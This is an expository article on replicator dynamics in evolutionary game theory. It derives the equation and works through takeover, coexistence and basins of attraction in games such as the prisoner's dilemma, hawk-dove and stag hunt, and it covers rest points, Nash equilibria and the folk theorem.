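# Replicator dynamics: when one type takes over, when types coexist, and how large the basins of attraction are

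## The replicator equation and the simplex

The replicator equation is a differential equation that gives the rate at which each type's share of a population changes when several types compete and the success of each depends on how common the others are. A type is a group of individuals that all play the same pure strategy, or fixed way of behaving. Types that earn more than the population average grow, and types that earn less shrink. Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation into the study of animal conflict in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. According to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, it is still the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory, the study of games played by whole populations. People use it to find out whether one type will take over, whether several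 can coexist, and how far the answer depends on where the population starts.

### Payoffs and random encounters

The payoff matrix A, a square table of numbers, describes the game in the equation. The entry aᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the payoff that an individual of type i gets from meeting one of type j. The online textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* gives an example with two types of animals, Hawks and Doves, that find food. Two Doves share the food, a Hawk takes most of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and end up with nothing.

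| | against a Dove | against a Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Dove | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff to a Hawk | 3 | 0 |

One table is enough because the game is symmetric, meaning both animals have the same options and neither has a special role such as buyer or seller. In biology the payoff is reproductive success, measured as a growth rate, so the entries of A may be negative, as *Redefining Fitness* (2025) notes.

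The population state is the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of the shares of all n types. Shares are non-negative and sum to 1. If individuals meet at random, the next opponent is of type j with probability xⱼ, so an individual of type i can expect the payoff

(Ax)ᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ.

The average payoff in the population is then

x·Ax = x₁(Ax)₁ + x₂(Ax)₂ + … + xₙ(Ax)ₙ.

Suppose that 60% of the animals are Doves. A Dove's expected payoff is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, a Hawk's is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the average is 1.68. Hawks do better for now, but as they spread they meet one another more often, and their payoff falls. The payoffs depend on the shares and also change them, so the outcome is usually not obvious from the table.

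The payoffs (Ax)ᵢ are linear in the shares because encounters are between pairs. Interactions in larger groups often produce nonlinear payoff functions, which then replace (Ax)ᵢ in the equation. Taylor and Jonker started from general payoff functions and treated the matrix as a special case.

### Drawing the simplex

The simplex is the set of all population states. With two types, the share of type 1 determines the state because the two shares sum to one, so the simplex is a line segment. Everyone is type 1 at one end and type 2 at the other, and the midpoint is an even split.

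With three types the simplex is a triangle, usually drawn with equal sides. Each corner, or vertex, represents a population of one type only. The share of type 1 at any point is the point's distance from the side opposite corner 1, as a fraction of the triangle's height, so each type has a share of one third at the centre. On each side of the triangle one type is missing, and the side is the segment for the two-type game between the other two. With four types the simplex is a tetrahedron. With more than four it can't be drawn, but the same terms apply. A face is the set of states in which one or more particular types are missing, and an interior state is one in which every type is present. As the population changes, its state moves through the simplex along a curve called its trajectory.

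### The derivation from growth

Taylor and Jonker imagined a population of individuals that each keep one pure strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring, with a single parent for each. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of type i and N the size of the whole population, so that xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Their simplest hypothesis is exponential growth or decay at a current rate rᵢ:

dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ.

Adding up over all types gives dN/dt = r̄N, where r̄ = x₁r₁ + … + xₙrₙ is the average growth rate. The ordinary rule for differentiating a quotient then gives the change in the share:

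dxᵢ/dt = (dnᵢ/dt)/N − (nᵢ/N) × (dN/dt)/N = xᵢrᵢ − xᵢr̄.

The game comes in only now. If the growth rate of each type equals its expected payoff, rᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ, then r̄ is the average payoff and the result is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

In the example with 60% Doves, the Dove share changes at the rate 0.6 × (1.6 − 1.68) = −0.048. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the population, which may grow or shrink. If every payoff is negative, the type that shrinks most slowly gains share.

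The derivation assumes that the game is the only source of differences in growth. Tarnita and Traulsen show what happens without this assumption. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of interacting species in ecology, in which each type also has an intrinsic growth rate, the rate at which it would grow when rare and without any interactions. For two types with intrinsic rates r₁ and r₂ and game payoffs f₁ and f₂, they obtain

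dx₁/dt = (n₁ + n₂) x₁x₂ [(r₁ − r₂)/(n₁ + n₂) + f₁ − f₂].

If the intrinsic rates are equal, the fraction vanishes. The factor n₁ + n₂ in front then changes only the speed along a trajectory, and the trajectory is that of the replicator equation. In *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) make the same argument for a wider class of growth laws. If the rates differ and the population stays bounded, the total number of individuals remains in the formula, so there is no equation for the shares alone.

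The difference can change a prediction. In one of their examples, type 1 has payoffs of −3 against its own kind and −5 against type 2, while type 2 has payoffs of 1 against type 1 and −4 against its own kind. Type 2 takes over if the intrinsic rates are equal, but both types persist if the rates are 1.5 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. The theorems about the equation still hold, but anyone who predicts an outcome from a payoff table measured in bacteria or tumour cells could get it wrong.

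### The derivation from copying

The equation can hold without births or deaths. Taylor and Jonker already allowed for individuals who switch to strategies that are doing well, and much of the work on human behaviour relies on this interpretation. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), for instance, applies it to the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop.

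Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give a copying rule that leads exactly to the replicator equation. From time to time an individual picks another at random and compares payoffs. If the other earns no more, nothing happens. If the other earns more, the individual copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Encounters between types i and j occur in proportion to xᵢxⱼ, and all the switching goes towards the better-paid type, so the net flow from j to i is

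α xᵢxⱼ [(Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ],

where the constant α measures how readily people switch. Summing over all j gives αxᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax], which is the replicator equation on a clock that runs α times as fast.

Under the replicator equation, where the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference, a type grows when its payoff exceeds the population mean. The threshold becomes the median if people copy anyone who earns more, however small the margin. A single very successful type can pull the mean far above the median, and a type whose payoff lies between the two then grows under the second rule but shrinks under the first.

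Both derivations treat the shares as smooth functions of time. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) explains that this strictly requires either an infinitely large population or interpreting xᵢ as an expected value. The equation has no random terms, so the same starting state always leads to the same future.

### Four facts about the equation

**Shares keep summing to 1.** Adding the equation up over all types shows that the sum of the shares changes at rate x·Ax − (x₁ + … + xₙ) x·Ax. This rate is zero when the shares sum to 1, so the sum stays at 1.

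**An absent type never appears.** The right-hand side of the equation for type i has the factor xᵢ, so a share of zero stays at zero. Every face of the simplex is therefore invariant, meaning that a population that starts on a face stays there. Its shares follow the replicator equation for the game restricted to the types on that face. The equation includes no mutation or other source of new types, so testing whether a missing type could invade requires adding it at a small positive share.

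**Adding a constant to a column of A changes nothing.** Suppose one adds c to every entry of column j. Everyone now earns c more whenever they meet type j, so each expected payoff rises by cxⱼ. The average rises by cxⱼ as well, and the difference between them stays as it was. One can use this freedom to turn every diagonal entry into zero, which leaves only two numbers to study in a two-type game. The Hawk–Dove table becomes

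| | against a Dove | against a Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | 1 | 0 |

after one subtracts 2 from the first column and nothing from the second. The motion is the same, although the payoffs that the animals receive are not. The average payoff along a trajectory does change, so one cannot use the simplified table to judge how well off the population is.

There is even more freedom in choosing the payoff matrix if it may vary with the population state. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) proves that any replicator dynamics with polynomial payoffs also arises from a zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. One such matrix has (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ in row i and column j. Type i then earns (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax, the average payoff is zero, and the equation is unchanged. Observing how the shares change is therefore not enough to identify the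 game.

**The log of the ratio of two shares changes at the rate of their payoff difference.** As long as xᵢ is positive, the derivative of log xᵢ is (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Subtracting the same expression for type j removes the average payoff, and what remains is

d/dt log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ.

The rest of the population affects which of two types gains on the other only through those two types' payoffs. A type can lose share and still gain on a rival that is losing share faster.

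### Why takeover is never complete

Fixation means takeover by one type. Under the replicator equation it is a limit: the share of the winner tends to 1 but does not get there in finite time. To see why, let K be the gap between the largest and the smallest entry of A. No type can fall short of the average payoff by more than K, so log xᵢ cannot fall faster than K per unit of time, and

xᵢ(t) ≥ xᵢ(0) × exp(−Kt).

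The right-hand side is positive at every time t, so a type that is present at the start never disappears completely, though its frequency may become very small.

Bratus and colleagues consider constant payoffs, where each type grows at a fixed rate whatever the others do. The ratio of any inferior type to the best one then decays exponentially. If one of two types has an advantage of 0.1 per unit of time and starts at 1% of the population, it takes about 46 units to reach one half and another 46 to reach 99%. It reaches 99.9% after 115 units and 99.99% after 138, and each further nine takes about another 23. In a population of a thousand, however, a share of 0.01% is a tenth of an individual, so the last stage depends on chance and requires models of finite populations.

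### Rest points, stability and basins

A rest point is a population state that the equation leaves unchanged. For each type, either the share is zero or the payoff equals the average, so at a rest point all the types that are present earn the same. Every vertex qualifies, because a population of one type has nothing to select from. With x as the share of Doves, the food example reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

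and the rest points are x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1.

Small disturbances can move a population away from a rest point, so it matters what happens next. The definitions here follow Hofbauer and Sigmund. A rest point is stable if trajectories stay arbitrarily close to it whenever they start close enough. It is attracting if all trajectories that start near it converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting. Neither property implies the other. A population can circle a stable rest point forever without approaching it, and in principle a trajectory can move far from an attracting rest point before converging to it. A rest point is globally stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts with all of the rest point's types present converges to it. Convergence from other states is impossible because missing types do not return.

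In the food example the even split is globally stable. *Replicator Dynamics* follows two populations numerically, one that starts with 60% Doves and one with 40%, and after one unit of time they stand at 56.1% and 43.9%. The two vertices are unstable; a few Hawks among Doves, or a few Doves among Hawks, are enough to set the population moving. (Usage varies. Taylor and Jonker call a rest point stable if nearby trajectories converge to it, and the textbook chapter uses "stable population" for any rest point at all.)

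The basin of attraction of a rest point is the set of starting states from which the population converges to it. Here the basin of the even split is the whole interior of the segment. Other games divide the simplex into more than one basin. For example, if two individuals earn 1 when they do the same thing and −1 when they do not, whichever type starts in the majority takes over, so each vertex has half the segment as its basin. The boundary between two basins is called a separatrix, and in this game it is the single point x = ½.

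A further definition comes from classical game theory and makes no reference to time. It needs the notion of a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among the pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Such probabilities also form a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so the same x can stand for a population of fixed types or for a single player who randomises. A state x is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy z earns more against it than its own mixture does:

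z·Ax ≤ x·Ax for every z.

Checking the pure strategies is enough, because a mixture earns an average of what its components earn. The equilibrium x is strict if every other strategy earns strictly less. Only a vertex can be strict, because all the types present in a mixed equilibrium earn the same, so each does as well as the mixture. The even split of Hawks and Doves is a Nash equilibrium where everyone earns 1.5, but it is not strict. Both vertices are rest points, but neither is a Nash equilibrium.

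### Where the equation came from

Taylor and Jonker added dynamics to a static idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare mutant can beat once most of the population has adopted it. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked for such a strategy in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, and put the average payoffs in a table. To test a strategy, they compared the payoffs that all five earned against it. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5, while the timid Mouse averaged 19.5 and the Bully 4.9, so Hawk was not evolutionarily stable. They also predicted which strategies would come to predominate, but their paper contains no equation of motion. Taylor and Jonker wrote that others,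 too, had made claims about behaviour away from an evolutionarily stable state, sometimes with the help of simulations, but that they knew of no systematic attempt to define the dynamics.

Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation five years later, in 1983. They took the name from the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "replicator", which means anything that gives rise to copies of itself and occurs in variants that may differ in how many copies they leave. Recent papers such as *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) usually credit the 1978 paper for the equation and Schuster and Sigmund for the name.

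The mathematics is older than the work credited here. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) traces the equation to population genetics, where Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had studied how selection changes the frequencies of alleles, the variants of a gene. In that setting, xᵢ is the frequency of allele i, and aᵢⱼ is the chance that an individual with alleles i and j survives to adulthood. Survival doesn't depend on which parent contributed which allele, so aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Geneticists had known the continuous-time equation for such symmetric matrices since the 1930s.

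Another version came from chemistry, where from 1971 onwards Manfred Eigen, later with Schuster, modelled self-copying strands of RNA or DNA in a reactor with an outflow that keeps their total concentration constant. The outflow removes all strands at the same relative rate, so it plays the same role as the average payoff. Bratus and colleagues also credit a group of Soviet scientists, including Vadim Ratner and Yuri Svirezhev, with arriving at such systems independently. Taylor and Jonker's contribution was to treat the numbers in the matrix as payoffs in a game between animals, where the two opponents need not gain equally.

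## Two types: the complete solution

With only two types, a single number fixes the population state, and the replicator equation has a complete solution. Let x be the share of type 1, and write the payoffs as

| | against type 1 | against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | a | b |
| Payoff to type 2 | c | d |

An individual of type 1 expects f₁ = ax + b(1 − x), and one of type 2 expects f₂ = cx + d(1 − x). The population average is xf₁ + (1 − x)f₂, so type 1 exceeds it by

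f₁ − xf₁ − (1 − x)f₂ = (1 − x)(f₁ − f₂).

Multiplying by x and writing out the payoffs gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both types are present, so it affects only the speed of change. The direction depends on the sign of the bracket, which is the payoff advantage of type 1 over type 2. This advantage changes linearly with x, from close to b − d when type 1 is rare to close to a − c when nearly everyone is type 1. Unless it is zero throughout, it crosses zero at most once, so the signs of b − d and a − c determine the outcome.

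### Every case

| Payoffs | What happens when both types are present |
|---|---|
| a > c and b > d | Type 1 takes over |
| a < c and b < d | Type 2 takes over |
| a < c and b > d | Both persist, and x tends to a mixed state x* |
| a > c and b < d | Type 1 takes over from above a threshold x*, type 2 from below it |
| a = c and b = d | The shares never change |

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) counts three generic outcomes, meaning outcomes that survive a small change in the payoffs: one type takes over, the two types coexist stably, or both vertices are stable. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* counts four because it lists takeover by each type separately.

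Neutrality, the last row, is not generic. The two types earn the same in every population state, so every point of the segment is a rest point and a disturbed population simply stays where the disturbance left it. The payoffs need not be constant for this to happen. If both types earn 3 against type 1 and 1 against type 2, everyone does better when type 1 is common, but neither type gains on the other. (In a finite population even this game isn't neutral. Nobody meets himself, so an individual of type 1 has slightly fewer type 1 opponents than an individual of type 2 has, and Taylor and colleagues show that selection then favours type 2.)

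If only one of the two differences is zero, the type favored by the other difference still takes over, but one stage of the takeover is slow. Suppose that b = d and a − c = 1. Type 1 then has an advantage only when it meets its own type, and the equation becomes dx/dt = x²(1 − x). Starting from 1%, type 1 needs about 103 units of time to reach one half, compared with 4.6 if it had a constant advantage of 1. In the opposite case, a = c and b > d, type 1 spreads quickly at first, but the remaining share of type 2 shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

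### The mixed rest point

At a mixed rest point the bracket is zero, so (a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x), and therefore

x* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b).

This number lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when a − c and d − b have the same sign. If both are negative, each type does better than the other when it is rare, and the game is called a coexistence game. If both are positive, each type does better than the other when it is common, and the game is called a coordination game.

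Because the bracket is linear and vanishes at x*, the whole equation factorises:

dx/dt = (a − c + d − b) x(1 − x)(x − x*).

Close to x* one can replace x(1 − x) by x*(1 − x*). A small deviation x − x* then changes at the constant relative rate

λ = (a − c + d − b) x*(1 − x*) = (a − c)(d − b)/(a − c + d − b).

In a coexistence game λ is negative, and deviations die out like exp(λt). In a coordination game λ is positive, and they grow at that rate until the population is too far from x* for the approximation to hold. For coexistence the formula has a convenient reading. Type 1 grows at the rate b − d when it is rare, type 2 grows at the rate c − a when it is rare, and

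1/|λ| = 1/(b − d) + 1/(c − a).

The population therefore always returns to the mixed state more slowly than either type initially spreads. Even when both types invade easily, the return can take some time, and it is slow if either type invades weakly.

Taylor and Jonker observed that with two pure strategies, an equilibrium is evolutionarily stable exactly when its linear rate is negative, except at borderline payoffs. With three or more strategies, the two conditions can differ. The formula for x* also holds in some modified models. In *Density games* (2013), where growth also depends on the numbers of individuals, the mixed share and stability conditions are the same as long as the types have equal intrinsic growth rates.

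### Prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Take a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, with cooperators as type 1. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Here a − c = −2 and b − d = −1, so defection is better whatever the state, and

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

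Defection takes over from every state that includes defectors. As the cooperators' share x falls, the average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls with it, from 3 when everyone cooperates towards 1 as cooperators disappear. Selection for the type with the higher payoff makes everyone worse off, because each defector gains at the cooperators' expense.

This equation is simple enough to integrate by hand. Separating the variables and splitting the fraction gives

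[1/x + ½/(1 − x) − ½/(1 + x)] dx = −dt,

and the integral of the left side is log[x/√(1 − x²)]. The quantity x/√(1 − x²) therefore shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time, and the time needed to go from a share x₀ of cooperators to a smaller share x₁ is

t = log[x₀/√(1 − x₀²)] − log[x₁/√(1 − x₁²)].

In a population that starts with 99% cooperators, their share takes 2.5 units of time to fall to 50% and another 4.1 to fall to 1%. Each further tenfold reduction in their share takes 2.3 units. The first stage is faster because a defector's advantage is almost 2 among cooperators but only about 1 among other defectors.

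### Hawks and Doves with injuries

The food example had no injuries. In the standard hawk-dove game two animals contest a prize G, and the loser of an escalated fight pays a cost C. Hawks always escalate. Doves retreat from a Hawk, and when two Doves meet each is equally likely to win. With G = 2 and C = 8, and with Hawks as type 1, the payoffs are a = (2 − 8)/2 = −3, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1. The equation is

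dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 4x).

Hawks increase when their share is below 1/4 and decrease when it is above, so the stable equilibrium is x* = 1/4. The linear rate there is λ = (−3)(−1)/(−4) = −0.75, so a small disturbance halves about every 0.92 units of time. Rare Hawks among Doves grow at rate 1 and rare Doves among Hawks at rate 3, both faster than the rate of 0.75 at which small disturbances shrink near x*.

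When C > G, Sigmund obtains a Hawk share of G/C, so escalation becomes rarer as injuries become more severe. If C is no larger than G, Hawks take over. The animals would do better if all of them were Doves. With G = 2 and C = 8, everyone would then earn 1, compared with 0.75 in the mixed state. The mixed state is stable in a single population, but it becomes unstable when the opponents belong to a second population that evolves separately.

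### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told of hunters who could catch a deer only if all stayed at their posts, and who would each abandon the hunt if a hare came within reach. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns the story into a game for two. Hunting stag together pays 4 each, hunting stag alone pays nothing, and hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other does. With stag hunters as type 1, a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3, so

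dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The threshold is x* = 3/4. Stag hunting takes over from any starting point above it and hare hunting from any point below, so stag's basin is 1/4 of the segment and hare's is 3/4. Deviations from the threshold grow at the rate 0.75, the same rate at which deviations shrink in the hawk-dove game. The rates match because the share y of hare hunters follows dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(1 − 4y), which is the equation for the share of Hawks with time reversed.

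Populations that start almost the same diverge if they are on opposite sides of the threshold. Integrating as before shows that a population with 76% stag hunters reaches 99% after 7.3 units of time, while one with 74% falls to 1% after 5.8. Skyrms uses the game as a model of the social contract, with hare hunting as the state of nature, and asks how a population could get from hare to stag. It can't under the replicator equation, because a few stag hunters among many hare hunters earn almost nothing, and the population returns to hare hunting.

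### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and game theorists rank them in two ways. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives everyone the highest payoff, which here is stag, with 4 rather than 3. The risk-dominant type is the one that does better when both types are equally common. Against an even mixture, a stag hunter expects 2 and a hare hunter 3, so hare is risk-dominant. For the same reason, a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to hunt stag or hare would choose hare.

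In every symmetric two-type coordination game the risk-dominant type has the larger basin. The proof needs only the direction of motion at the midpoint. At x = ½ the payoff advantage of type 1 is (a + b − c − d)/2. If type 1 is risk-dominant, this is positive, so x rises from ½, and the threshold must lie below ½. The basin of type 1 then covers the midpoint and everything above it, which is more than half of the segment. The formula for x* gives the exact sizes:

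basin of type 1 : basin of type 2 = (a − c) : (d − b).

Each number in this ratio is what an individual loses by deviating when everyone else is of the given type. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters loses 1 and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters loses 3, so the stag and hare basins are in the ratio 1 : 3. If the two losses are equal, neither type is risk-dominant and each basin is half the segment.

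Payoff dominance compares a with d, but the motion does not depend on this comparison. Adding 2 to both payoffs against a hare hunter gives two hare hunters 5 each and a lone stag hunter 2. Hare hunting is now payoff-dominant, but every trajectory is the same as before, because adding a constant to a column does not change the difference between the two types' payoffs. Sigmund gives a more extreme example with payoffs 2, −100, 0 and 1. Everyone is better off if all play the first strategy, but its basin is only 2/103 of the segment, just under 2%.

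Fixing the payoff scale lets us see all possible combinations. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) sets the payoff for agreeing on strategy A at 1 and for agreeing on B at 0, which makes A payoff-dominant. The other two payoffs are S < 0 for A against B and T < 1 for B against A. The threshold share of A is S/(S + T − 1). A therefore has the larger basin when T < 1 + S, and B does when T > 1 + S, so a payoff-dominant strategy may or may not be risk-dominant.

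Repeating a game can move the threshold. Sigmund considers a prisoner's dilemma that lasts m rounds on average, with only two types. One defects in every round, and the other plays Tit for Tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The payoffs are a = 10m, b = −5, c = 15 and d = 0. If m exceeds 1.5, this is a coordination game, and the share of Tit for Tat needed for a takeover is

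x* = 5/(10m − 10) = 1/(2m − 2).

With two rounds on average the threshold is one half, and with ten it is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff in either case, but Tit for Tat is also risk-dominant only when games average more than two rounds. Repetition never removes the threshold, so a single Tit for Tat player in a very large population of defectors still fails.

If every starting share is equally likely, the size of a basin is the probability that a population ends up at its equilibrium, so stag hunting wins a quarter of the time. But if populations start with nearly everyone hunting hare, stag hunting never wins, and the size of its basin is irrelevant. Chance also matters in a finite population. Under weak selection, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral one if its type's threshold is below one third, rather than one half.

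### When payoffs are not linear

With nonlinear payoffs, such as those from encounters in larger groups, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x), where g(x) is type 1's payoff advantage in state x and may be any smooth function.

Much of the analysis still holds because the state still moves along a segment. A population can't cycle, since it would have to pass the same point in both directions, so it always converges to a rest point. Type 1 spreads when rare if g is positive near x = 0, and it resists invasion if g is positive near x = 1. If g crosses zero at every mixed rest point, stable and unstable rest points alternate along the segment. If g only rises or only falls, it has at most one zero, and the table of cases still holds. *Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion* (2022) gives an example in which types differ in how much they mix with others, and contact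 spreads both something useful and something harmful. For one standard way of combining the benefit and the harm, a mutant type's advantage falls steadily as it spreads. Checking whether each type spreads when rare is then enough to distinguish takeover from coexistence, and the two vertices cannot both be stable.

Now g may cross zero more than once. Suppose that individuals meet at random in groups of three. A public good worth 8 to each member appears if at least m of them contribute, and each contributor gives up 3. Let type 1 be the contributors. An individual's gain from contributing depends on whether none, one or both of the others contribute.

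| Contributors needed | Gain if 0, 1 or 2 others contribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 5, −3, −3 | Coexistence at x = 0.39 |
| m = 2 | −3, 5, −3 | Contributors die out below x = 0.25 and settle at 0.75 above it |
| m = 3 | −3, −3, 5 | Contributors die out below x = 0.61 and take over above it |

The case m = 2 has no counterpart in games between pairs. Its advantage function is g(x) = 16x(1 − x) − 3, which has zeros at 1/4 and 3/4. One of the two stable states is a vertex and the other is mixed, so contributors either vanish or persist alongside free riders, depending on their initial share.

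Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show how much one can read from such a list of gains. Let δₖ be the gain from playing type 1 when k of the n other group members do. Averaging over random groups gives

g(x) = Σ C(n, k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ δₖ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For pairs, n = 1, δ₀ = b − d and δ₁ = a − c. Polynomials of this form have a useful property: the number of zeros between 0 and 1, counted with multiplicity, equals the number of sign changes in the list δ₀, …, δₙ or falls short of it by an even number. The first non-zero gain determines whether the vertex x = 0 is stable, and the last one does the same for x = 1.

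With no sign change, one type takes over. With one sign change, there is exactly one mixed rest point, and the game behaves like a two-player coexistence or coordination game, whatever the group size. With two, there are either two mixed rest points or none, except in the borderline case where the two merge. Determining which case applies requires finding the largest or smallest value of g. With three or more, the list still limits the possible outcomes, but finding the actual one is much harder.

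For public goods with a fixed cost of contributing, one often needs to know only the shape of the benefit. Peña and colleagues find that if each further contributor adds less than the one before, there is at most one mixed rest point, which is stable if it exists. If each adds more, there is again at most one, but it is a threshold between two stable vertices. An S-shaped benefit, which first accelerates and then levels off, allows both a threshold and a stable mixture. Earlier authors had reached many of these results by long calculations for one payoff function at a time.

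The two mixed rest points can also disappear when a payoff changes slightly. In the groups of three with m = 2, raising the cost from 3 moves them towards each other, and at a cost of 4 they merge at x = ½. Above that cost contributors always die out, but if the cost is only just above 4, the population changes very slowly near x = ½, because g is barely negative there. At a cost of 5, the fall from 99% contributors to 1% takes 3.6 units of time. At a cost of 4.01 it takes 33, and for most of that time the population stays close to an even split. An observer who saw the population only during this slow period could easily mistake it for stable coexistence. *Diauxic Growth at the Mesoscopic Scale* (2020) studies advantage functions of this kind, polynomials that differ by a small constant from one with a double zero.

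## Rest points, Nash equilibria and the loss of inferior types

With three or more types, the trajectories have no general formula, but one can still find all the rest points by solving linear equations, check which ones resist invaders, and prove that certain types must disappear.

### Counting rest points

A state is a rest point exactly when all the types present earn the same payoff, because that payoff is then the average.

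At a rest point, all the types present earn equal payoffs, so every rest point can be found by checking each set of types in turn. For a set of m types, equal payoffs give m − 1 linear equations, and the requirement that the shares sum to 1 gives one more, so there are m equations for m unknown shares. A solution counts only if all m shares are positive. Sigmund notes that there is generically one rest point or none in the interior of each face, meaning the states in which exactly a given set of types is present. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of n types, so except in degenerate games, three types allow at most 7 rest points and ten types at most 1,023. In degenerate games, the equations have many solutions and whole lines of states are at rest.

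The following game comes from Viossat's *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011).

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The three vertices are rest points, and so is the midpoint of each side, where the two types present each earn 1.5. An interior rest point would need 3x₁ = 3x₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. This gives x₁ = x₂ and then x₃ = −x₁, which is impossible. The game therefore has six rest points.

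### Invasion eigenvalues

Let z be a rest point where type j is absent. If a few individuals of type j arrive, their share initially changes at the relative rate

λⱼ = (Az)ⱼ − z·Az,

which is their payoff minus the population average. This number is the invasion eigenvalue of type j at z.

The quantity λⱼ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian at z, the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand sides, which describes how small disturbances grow or shrink. For type j the right-hand side is xⱼ[(Ax)ⱼ − x·Ax]. Its derivative with respect to any other share has a factor xⱼ, which is zero at z. Its derivative with respect to xⱼ at z is the bracket, which equals λⱼ. Row j of the Jacobian is therefore zero except for λⱼ on the diagonal. The other eigenvalues describe disturbances within the face, among the types already present.

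At a vertex where everyone is of type i, all the other types are absent. With their shares as coordinates, the whole Jacobian is diagonal, and the entry for type j is

λⱼ = aⱼᵢ − aᵢᵢ.

All these entries are negative exactly when

aᵢᵢ > aⱼᵢ for every j other than i.

The local condition for fixation is that type i's payoff against itself is the largest entry in its column. Type i then resists every rare invader. Invaders can be checked one at a time because, even if several arrive together, they still meet type i almost always, and their rare encounters with one another hardly affect their payoffs. The condition guarantees takeover only from states near the vertex, and several vertices can satisfy it at once, as all three do in Viossat's game.

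The stability of a mixed rest point depends on both kinds of eigenvalue. Where types 1 and 2 are equally common, type 3 would earn 2 while the others earn 1.5, so its invasion eigenvalue is 0.5. Where types 1 and 3 are equally common, type 2 would earn 0, and its invasion eigenvalue is −1.5. This state is still unstable, because types 1 and 3 play a coordination game and any imbalance between them grows at the rate 0.5. Interior trajectories reach it only along the separatrix between the basins of vertices 1 and 3.

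A rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of its invasion eigenvalues is positive, because the types present all earn the average payoff and only an absent type could earn more. This condition leaves five Nash equilibria in Viossat's game, since type 3 can invade the even split of types 1 and 2. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the number of Nash equilibria is odd if none of them has a zero eigenvalue.

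They also use the dynamics to prove that every game has at least one. Add a small amount of immigration ε to each type and compensate for it in the growth rates:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax − nε] + ε.

The shares still sum to 1, but a missing type now appears at the rate ε, so the motion on the boundary points into the simplex. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, there is a rest point in the interior. At this point the bracket equals −ε/xᵢ, so (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax is less than nε for every type. As ε tends to 0, these rest points accumulate at some state where no type earns more than the average, which makes that state a Nash equilibrium.

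### The folk theorem

Four results connect Nash equilibria with the motion of the population. Game theorists call them the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a Nash equilibrium z, no type earns more than z·Az, which is the average payoff of the types present. Every type present must therefore earn exactly z·Az, because if any earned less, the average would be below z·Az.

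Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Such an equilibrium is a vertex, where the whole population is of one type i and any other type would earn less. By continuity, there are ε > 0 and δ > 0 such that every other type earns at least ε less than type i whenever xᵢ > 1 − δ. Type i then earns more than the average, so xᵢ rises and the population stays in this region. For every other type j, log(xⱼ/xᵢ) falls at a rate of at least ε, so xⱼ tends to zero.

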